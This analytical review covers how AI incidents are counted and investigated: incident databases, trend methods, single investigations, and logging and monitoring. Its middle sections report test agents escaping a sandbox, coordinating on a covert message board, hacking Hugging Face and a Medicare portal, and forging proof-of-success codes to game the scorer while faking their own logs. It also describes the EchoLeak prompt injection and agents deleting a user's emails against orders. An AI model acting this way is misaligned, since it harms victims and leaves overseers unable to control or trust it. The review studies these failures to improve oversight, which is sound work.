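Reports quadruple even though each use has become half as risky. An analyst who divided reports by use would see no change, because there are 0.05 reports per million uses in both years. To see the improvement, the analyst would also have to know that an incident had become twice as likely to be recorded. Medicine has estimates of how much its reporting systems miss, but AI has nothing comparable. The number of actual incidents has also doubled, so the public is not better off in every sense.

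Small yearly counts can vary widely by chance. If incidents occur independently and the expected number of reports is 5 a year, the actual number will be between 1 and 10 in about 98% of years, so a rise from 3 reports to 8 could be due to chance alone.

An event's chance of reaching a database could easily be as low as 5%. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between the two. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the record and judge it to be within scope. If each filter let through 60% of the cases that reached it, fewer than 5% would enter the database. Mengesha and colleagues also cite American surveys, conducted between 2005 and 2017, in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

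These databases are more likely to include some harms than others. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user may be in the news the same day. If a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, the lender may replace it years later without anyone having identified the problem. In 2024 the United States accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's entries and India for about 2%.

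### Comparing trends instead of totals

Mengesha and colleagues use public data to try to separate harm from exposure. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and the period to cover. The analyst then estimates total harm (H) and exposure (E) for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by estimates combined from partial sources and then by experts' guesses. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, the analyst should give no answer.

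The log change in harm per unit of use is ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁), where H is harm and E is use (exposure) in periods 1 and 2. If use is growing, the method labels the problem "escalating" when harm per use rises and "mitigating" when it falls. If use is shrinking, the labels are "concentrating" and "receding", respectively. A simulation varies all four estimates within their margins of error and counts how often each label comes up. An adjustment then raises the share of "unclassifiable" results when the direction of the trend in either harm or use is in doubt.

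The main example is the question of how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when Americans sought support. The news databases were of little help. The OECD's monitor returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The main estimate came from other sources. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Extrapolating to all American chatbot users gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's figures also suggested that its default model responded undesirably in about 60% of them until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By this estimate, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million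 in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The problem counts as "mitigating" because harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled. In the simulation, that label had a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

The finding that chatbots became safer depends more on OpenAI than the method makes it appear. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses, so harm per conversation is that share, averaged over the year. The share comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which the researchers applied to every competitor. The finding may be right, but the news databases did not help confirm it.

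The method is more convincing for driverless cars, because American regulators require crash reports. Recorded crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven grew about 3.3-fold. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and the method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The 2025 mileage was extrapolated from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and from two estimates of its share of the industry's driving, 49% and 68%. Even with the higher share, which implies fewer miles, the 2025 rate is about 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

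Three other questions were unclassifiable: AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio). Nobody can measure exposure to the scams because scammers don't publish how many people they approach. A constant bias cancels out between two periods, which is why Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, but press attention to AI is not constant. In the worked example above, increased press attention doubled the chance of an incident being recorded and hid the whole improvement.

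### Sorting incidents into phases

Abraham and colleagues borrow from public health, where officials had to act during the COVID-19 pandemic on incomplete case counts. They describe six phases that a type of incident can pass through:

1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated
4. Endemic (persistently common), unmitigated
5. Endemic, mitigated
6. Rare, mitigated

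Each phase has its own response, from watching for early signs to mandatory reports and audits. To identify the phase, the researchers correct incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, as far as the data allow, then apply statistical rules to the size and direction of what is left.

The researchers tested this on driverless cars, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing within ten days. They compared the official collision counts with 75 news-based incidents from the AI Incident Database. The monthly counts had almost no relation to each other, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting barely improved the match. When the researchers sorted each month into a phase, the two records gave the same phase in 15% of months, against 10% expected by chance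 (a kappa of 0.06).

The comparison is a little unfair to the database. Its 75 incidents include Tesla crashes, which the paper later sets aside because a human was supervising the car. More than half the months had no news incident and so fell into the first phase. No month in the official record did, because California had a collision every month. The paper also counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, although there were only 74, so its exact figures may be wrong. It would still be unwise to use the news to track crashes month by month. The database did no better on the longer trend. Incidents per mile appeared to fall between 2020 and 2024, but the decline was too uncertain to distinguish from no change (p = 0.27).

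Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone cannot determine the phase and that a panel of experts should do it using the data. To demonstrate, they read the news reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first crash in California in 2016, a crash in June 2022 that marked the arrival of its rival Cruise, and the October 2023 accident after which Cruise left the market. The two Cruise events roughly bracket the riskiest period in the official data. But the researchers chose the turning points themselves instead of convening a panel, and they already knew the outcome. It is therefore an open question whether experts could do the same for an unfamiliar technology.

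There is no official record of deepfake incidents to check news reports against. The researchers used 296 incidents and estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting for media attention, they found that risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months. The jump appears under many different model settings. Their classification of the later period is less secure. Their own six-phase rules classed it as endemic and *mitigated*, but they changed this to *unmitigated* because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. That judgement is reasonable, but the two labels call for different policies and the data don't show which is correct.

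McGregor co-wrote both papers, and members of the same group, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, led both. Their agreement that raw counts mislead is therefore not independent confirmation, but the arithmetic is enough to establish the point.

### What news reports can establish

News reports are good evidence that a harm can happen. One well-documented wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error shows that such arrests occur. But a database entry records what sources allege, and Atherton and McGregor warn that the entry's title is not a finding of legal liability or technical cause. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI played a part, editors may have to reclassify or remove the entry. Anyone who relies on an entry should read the attached reports.

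The databases also show which kinds of harm recur. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of 426 incidents of malicious use involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Evidence from complaints to the FBI also supports the finding that fraud is a recurring harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million.

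The database is compiled largely from newspapers, so it cannot establish how common a harm is or whether it is growing. In early 2026 Atherton wrote on the database's blog that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later a Guardian headline announced that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, "study finds". McGregor lists the coverage among the database's achievements. The claim may well be true, but the database cannot confirm it, and the Guardian story can now be added to the database as another report.

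The share of AI news that covers incidents is no better a guide to how often they occur. The OECD observes that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to attract more attention. The decline could mean that AI is getting safer, or that newspapers are writing more about other AI topics, such as companies' stock prices.

News reports also usually can't establish what caused an incident. A reporter can describe what a chatbot wrote to a teenager but can rarely find out which change in training made it do so. The databases also miss events that nobody outside a company saw, unless the company discloses them. Only 2% of the incidents in MIT's tracker happened before the system's release. Developers test their models extensively before release, so the figure is probably low more because outsiders don't see those tests than because the tests rarely go wrong.

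## Investigations of single incidents

Finding the cause of an incident usually requires investigators to work through its logs and messages and question those involved. The best-documented case in AI is probably a break-in of July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team have each published an account. Together, these accounts explain the break-in far better than a news story could, but the outside team depended on OpenAI for its data and worked only on questions OpenAI had agreed to.

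### How the two companies found out

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had blocked the agents' internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the block through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. They then collected Hugging Face users' login credentials that were exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to parts of them, and downloaded four private code repositories.

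Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its AI-assisted monitoring, and shut the agents out on 13 July. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 logged actions. It knew how the attackers had got in and that they were AI agents, but not which model they ran on or whose they were. It had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data because the filters cannot distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

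OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents breaking into the company's internal systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, which was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably the hackers. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail.

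In its first public statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence directly follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face, so most readers would conclude that OpenAI had caught that attack. Its monitoring had actually caught the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own network, which the August report treats as a separate chain of events. OpenAI also called the main model "pre-release" in the statement. A week later, it added that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

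### What OpenAI disclosed about itself

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the most damaging facts in the case, the warnings the company had missed.

The trouble began on 8 May, in a training run. OpenAI had accidentally given an agent a task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried to break out through the package server, failed, and left a file there in the process. Four days later another agent with a similar problem left a note on the server asking whether anyone had the file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server was working as a message board. OpenAI then had at least three chances to stop what followed:

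- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package server, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, closed the holes they knew of, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had built a new board.

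Some OpenAI staff had therefore known about the message board since at least June. Yet OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or see why it mattered. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had worked, but the people who received them either misjudged them or did not communicate their judgement well.

### What the outsiders found

The outside team's report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on the same day. Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and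 files from the board. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set and covered most of the agents that had used the board. The investigators did not learn until then that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of a leading agent. If they had stopped after two days, they would probably have published that mistake.

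About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Many had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way.

METR's most surprising finding was that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their results would be checked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to forge the code that counts as proof of success. They held back from using forged codes because ExploitGym's published paper had led them to expect another check, on how they had obtained the code. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the forged codes would have passed.

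OpenAI's July statement had given a simpler explanation, that the models were trying to find the test's solutions, and its August report still lists solutions among the things they were looking for. The remedy depends on why agents hack. If they hack to steal answers, a developer should store the answers more securely. That will not help much if they hack because they have been given an impossible task and are trying to get around the scorer. In that case, the developer should start by removing the impossible tasks.

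### How far to trust the two reports

The agents under investigation had been working on ways to falsify logs, which investigators normally treat as their most reliable evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. All of these were small, obvious tests, and METR saw no sign of anything more ambitious. But agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, so METR cannot rule out that the agents changed some of the evidence in between.

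People also read only a small part of the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The team left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one early chart, and it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR considered whether GPT-5.6 Sol might be covering for the other agents, since it had taken part in the attack. The team noticed no lies but is not confident that it would have. METR's general account of the attack is probably accurate, since it is based on thousands of consistent messages, but its descriptions of individual agents' reasoning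 deserve more caution.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, while the team's private report had more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its decisions while drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

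The two reports came out on the same day but overlap less than a reader might expect. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR's report is much longer, at 91 pages to OpenAI's 37, but nearly all of it covers a single week. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything METR's team read dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had handled its own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

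METR checked what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's staff did. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired the firm to assist its outside lawyers. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own statements. The three warnings are very likely real, because the company had no reason to invent facts that embarrass it, but it is harder to know whether there were others.

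### Slower disclosures

Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it within nine days of the break-in. Others waited much longer for similar news.

On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been told to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team searched back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI described how the model had got in and said it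 had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

Staff at Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that the company also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee.

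Google's case became public through the press. In May, its Gemini models broke into the servers of three companies during a test by Irregular, a cybersecurity firm. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Irregular had apparently set up the test wrongly and that Gemini reportedly took no information. It also reports that Google confirmed the story in September, after The Wall Street Journal had published it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had until then been one of the few AI labs with no known security lapse.

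Anthropic announced three of its four break-ins on 30 July, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide to such cases by the law firm Sparke Helmore. Anthropic's October report added less serious events, including the false tip in Philadelphia and the 20 visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic could presumably have prevented the August applications if it had spotted the May ones promptly.

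| Case (2026) | Event | Developer detected it | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI and Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Google and three companies | May | Not known | Not known | By 19 September |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | Not known | By 9 September |
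| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August | Not known | Not known | 9 October |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Hugging Face is the only affected party in the table known to have detected the intrusion itself. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police each heard from the developer about twelve weeks after the event. For most of that time the developer had not noticed anything, but OpenAI also waited at least 29 days to give notice after documenting the Medicare breach.

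These delays are probably shorter than typical, because the table can include only cases that somebody has found and published. If an agent broke into a website in January and nobody has noticed yet, the delay for that incident is already longer than any in the table and still growing.

### What one case can and cannot show

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach shows that the company failed to notice the attack while it was happening, and that it had not permanently ended the tests after two earlier alerts. A database would record the breach as one incident, under cyberattacks or a similar heading. A regulator with only that entry might well order companies to install better alarms, which would address only the first failure.

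An investigation can also show how several faults combined. The breach depended on impossible tasks, a server that all the agents shared, reduced safeguards, and a model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The order of events also makes it likely that agents running on the research prototype had learned in training to leave each other notes. OpenAI had trained the prototype while the first message board was in use, and when staff closed that board, the agents soon found another way to leave notes. METR did not investigate whether they had learned the habit in training.

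Investigators have weaker evidence for claims about what would have prevented an incident. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have classified the attack as unsafe. METR thinks the cyber filters that OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this. Settling the matter would take an experiment, preferably with the model that did most of the hacking.

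The greatest weakness of a single investigation is that it provides almost no evidence of how common a failure is. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. This sample included only agents that had already found the board and were mostly using it to cheat, so the result doesn't show how willing these models are in general to commit crimes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000 agents, or 1.4% if there were 50,000.

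Even those percentages would be a misleading forecast. The agents read one another's messages, handed out assignments and urged each other on, so their decisions were not independent, and the breach is statistically closer to one event than to 700. A repeat of the tests might have produced no attack if the agent that started the board had given up on its task, or a larger one if Hugging Face had responded more slowly.

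Comparing several investigations gives a better idea of what tends to go wrong. In the Hugging Face, Medicare and visa cases, an agent could not finish its task in the expected way and looked for another. In the Gemini case and in Anthropic's break-ins, the fault lay at least partly with a test that somebody had wrongly connected to the internet. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. A developer can use these cases to decide what to check first, but not to estimate how often such incidents happen, because the cases came to light through a victim's alarm, a newspaper and searches by companies that chose to look.

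### Who should investigate

The developer has to investigate first because it holds the logs and can stop the agents. OpenAI's August report shows that a company will sometimes publish facts that make it look bad. But the company decides what to examine and when to publish, and its first account may flatter it, as OpenAI's July statement did. The victim is a useful check. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, so the public would have learned of it whatever OpenAI decided. But a victim sees only its own side of a break-in, and Services Australia seems not to have seen even that until OpenAI emailed it.

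An invited outsider can see more and see it quickly. METR's team was at OpenAI eight days after the first public statement, while the company was still working out what had happened. METR regards this as an excellent precedent, but some readers disagreed. One commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to grant outsiders "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence, or a law that forces companies to accept an investigation when an incident is severe enough.

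I think both are right about part of it, as the report's own history suggests.

 

METR got far more data by asking for it, but only because OpenAI agreed each time. Further requests could not have given METR access to subjects that the terms excluded.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the commenter's model, is an independent US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It can compel companies to hand over documents and witnesses to testify, but it cannot fine anyone or make rules. Airlines and manufacturers take part in investigations because the board needs their expertise, but they have no say in its conclusions. US law keeps those conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which reduces the conflict between learning from an accident and assigning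 blame for it.

An equivalent body for AI could have chosen its own dates for the Hugging Face investigation. It could have interviewed the staff who let the tests continue on 27 June, examined how OpenAI had trained the research prototype, and run experiments on the prototype under secure conditions. It could also have asked Google when it learned of the Gemini break-ins and whom it told. The body's independence from the rest of government would matter as much as its independence from the companies, because the government caused some of the delay in the Medicare case.

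Copying the NTSB would not be simple. METR's team could read its transcripts in six days only because OpenAI raised the team's usage limits tenfold and turned off the filters that had blocked the work. A public investigator would need comparable computing power and a model that the company under investigation does not control. Hugging Face managed with an open model, though on a much smaller set of logs. NTSB investigations often take a year or more. A developer may replace a model several times in that period, so an AI investigator would have to publish interim findings early. It would also need a severity threshold. Minor events, such as 20 unprocessed visa forms, probably do not justify sending a team, and a search of billions of runs can turn up far more of them than any agency could investigate.

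It is also harder to investigate a company based in another country. An American agency could compel OpenAI to answer questions about an Australian portal more easily than an Australian agency could. Australia's parliament has used its legal powers to obtain government emails and text messages about the Medicare breach, which became public on 23 November because a senator, Fatima Payman, had requested them and the responsible minister tabled them. They show almost hour by hour what officials did with OpenAI's email, but government files can reveal little about what happened inside OpenAI in the four weeks before it sent that email.

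## Monitoring of AI systems in use

Investigators can use only the data that someone chose to keep before an incident. Post-deployment monitoring collects such data routinely. It can reveal problems that nobody has reported and measure exposure, which news databases cannot do. But developers hold most of the data, and the methods are new. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes a March 2026 report in which NIST found that far more effort goes into testing systems before release than into monitoring them afterwards.

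### Linking use to harm

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect and connect three kinds of data. The table gives examples of data an official could request.

| Kind of data | Who usually has it | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| How companies build models into products | Companies that host models | Volume of use in each industry | Competitors could learn where the market has gaps |
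| How people use the products | Companies that build applications | The purpose of requests, such as screening job applicants | Chats are private, and people who agree to share them may not be typical |
| Incidents and impacts | Companies and outside observers | Refused requests and closed accounts | A company may look less hard for misuse if it has to report what it finds |

Suppose a model gives lower scores to job applicants with certain names. Complaints might reveal a few cases at one employer. Data from the model's host could show that hundreds of employers rely on the same model, and data from the companies that build software on it could show how many of those employers let it rank applicants. An official could then estimate how many people the fault might affect and decide whom to warn.

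Stein and colleagues argue largely from other industries and don't test their idea on AI data. The US Food and Drug Administration combines data on whole populations with individual doctors' observations, and can add a warning to a drug or take it off the market. Linking data may be harder for AI because several companies can each see part of the same event. When someone uses Duolingo Max, a language-learning product built on OpenAI's GPT-4, Duolingo receives the user's data and OpenAI processes it too. Governments could begin by asking companies for simple figures, such as the number of users. But the companies most willing to answer may not be typical, so Stein and colleagues think companies may need to be legally required to provide safety-critical information.

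### What developers learn from their own data

Developers already analyse how people use their models. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for this purpose. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details, and software groups similar summaries. Analysts see descriptions of groups above a minimum size instead of the conversations. Anthropic has since studied the use of its programming agent, Claude Code, and of its models through other companies' software. The estimate of suicide-related conversations described earlier also depended on analysis by a developer, OpenAI.

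These studies are hard to compare. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, puts several side by side. Computing and mathematical work made up 36% of use on Claude.ai and about 37% on ChatGPT, but only 6.5% on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Some of that gap comes from Microsoft's method, which spreads general activities over many occupations. The figure for OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, is 58%, but that is a share of the text processed. A regulator who wanted to know how much programming people do with AI would have to agree on a common method with the companies before combining these numbers.

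Grouping also hides rare events. If three people ask a chatbot for help with a poison, their requests may never form a group large enough for an analyst to see. Developers therefore need separate filters for dangerous requests, and they publish some of what they catch in threat reports. OpenAI's February 2024 report covered hackers linked to governments, and its May 2024 report covered covert propaganda campaigns. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases.

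A threat report, like a news report, can show that a type of misuse exists but not how common it is, because a developer describes only the cases it has caught and chosen to publish. Requiring developers to report full counts might not solve this. Stein and colleagues point out that a company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it, and that the reported details may help other attackers.

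### What a log must hold

Statistics can show that something is wrong, but finding the cause usually takes a full record of what one agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what that record should contain. It covers causes in the system (its training, standing instructions and surrounding software), in the context (the task, the tools and the information the agent found), and in the agent's own errors, such as overlooking part of a request.

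One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices do not explain why Copilot complied. An investigator trying to find out would need records such as these:

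| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | The email, the user's request and the developer's standing instructions |
| Did a safeguard check the email? | What went into and came out of each filter |
| Did the model take the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognise it as suspicious and obey anyway? | The model's written reasoning and its responses |
| What data left, and where did it go? | Every use of a tool, with the result and any error |
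| Which version was running, and when? | Times, session codes, the version number and a list of recent changes |
| Does the fault happen again? | Settings such as the random seed, and access to the same version |

The model's written reasoning is one of the least reliable of these records, though it is the most tempting to rely on. It does not always match the process that produced the action. Running the same version again under the same conditions is a useful check. A developer's log is safer where the agent cannot write to it, since agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their own records.

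Even good logs are useful only if someone can interpret them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent and warns that collecting information does not by itself reduce risk.

### How long to keep it

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a standard period, and for longer when an investigation requires it. They cite Anthropic, which as of May 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers choose to have no data stored.

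Thirty days is short compared with the time companies have taken to notice incidents. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police after 72 days and discovered its January break-in only in August. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach within 54 days. All three incidents happened in the companies' own tests, so the rules for customers' data did not apply. But if customers' agents had done the same things and no filter had flagged them, the companies could have deleted all three logs under a 30-day rule before anyone looked. An extension would have preserved the logs only if someone had noticed the incidents within those 30 days.

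Under the EU's AI Act, makers of systems classed as high-risk will have to keep automatic logs for longer, at least six months. Six months would have been enough to preserve the records of the false tip and the Medicare breach, but the records of the January break-in could have expired by the end of July, just before Anthropic found it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would do more harm, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. This seems better than one long period for everything, which would cost more and mean storing many more private conversations.

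### Tracing an action to its operator

A log is useful only if an investigator can find the right one. The Philadelphia police had the text of the tip but no sign that an AI system had written it. Stein and colleagues want agents to carry identifiers that would show a website that its visitor is an AI agent and which developer is accountable for it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to store anonymised user and session codes with every log. Together, these measures would allow an affected organisation to contact the right company, and the company to find the run and the customer behind it, without publishing the customer's name.

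An identifier would work well for an agent that makes an honest mistake on somebody's website, but less well against criminals, who would remove it, or an agent trying to get around a restriction. The company running the agent could attach the identifier to all its outgoing traffic, so that the agent could not remove it. But the agent might still become untraceable if it took over another computer and continued from there.

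### Counting agents' tools from outside

Outsiders cannot read developers' logs, but they can study the tools that programmers publish for AI agents. Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute examined tools that let agents search a database, send an email or move money. Programmers usually bundle such tools into packages called servers, which follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Stein started with 73,338 possible servers from the websites GitHub and Smithery, and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. These contained 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

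A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and "action tools", which change something outside the agent. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with its classifications 81% of the time. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. About two thirds of all tools were for software and other computing work.

The institute did part of this work in a trial with British financial authorities, who wanted early signs of agents making payments. The number of servers with payment tools rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools rose 36-fold over the same period, so servers with payment tools seem to have grown roughly in line with tools overall.

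Published tools can give early warning. A Google Calendar tool by an independent programmer appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered its own and eight months before OpenAI did. But Stein had download figures for only a fifth of the servers, and a download does not show that an agent used the tool. The study also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool in it, so a programmer who installs a server only for its one reading tool is also counted as using its nine tools for acting. The 65% therefore measures what agents are equipped to do rather than their actual behavior.

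The method may not last, because agents that write their own tools as needed will have no reason to publish them. By February 2026, 62% of new servers already showed signs that an AI system had helped write them, up from 6% in January 2025.

### Counting misbehaviour in public transcripts

Users sometimes post screenshots when an AI agent does something alarming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses these posts to look for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the intentions of the system's users or developers. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

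The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from X, formerly Twitter. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A weaker language model discarded about 95% of them. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers were left with 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

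In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The highest-scoring case, the only one to reach 8, involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software package. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

The 698 incidents include cases in which an agent disobeyed but hid nothing, and others that could be incompetence rather than scheming. The researchers acknowledge that the more harmful cases, such as deleted databases, are especially hard to attribute to scheming. The total also depends heavily on the cut-off score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or minor misbehaviour, so requiring a 6 would leave 182. In a check on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with two experts' joint scores slightly better than the experts' individual scores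 agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but the sample is small and several of the incidents involve Claude itself.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI cannot easily explain the whole increase. But several popular agents came out during those five months, and nobody knows how much their use grew. If use also grew fivefold, the rate of misbehaviour did not change. Users may also have become better at posting convincing evidence.

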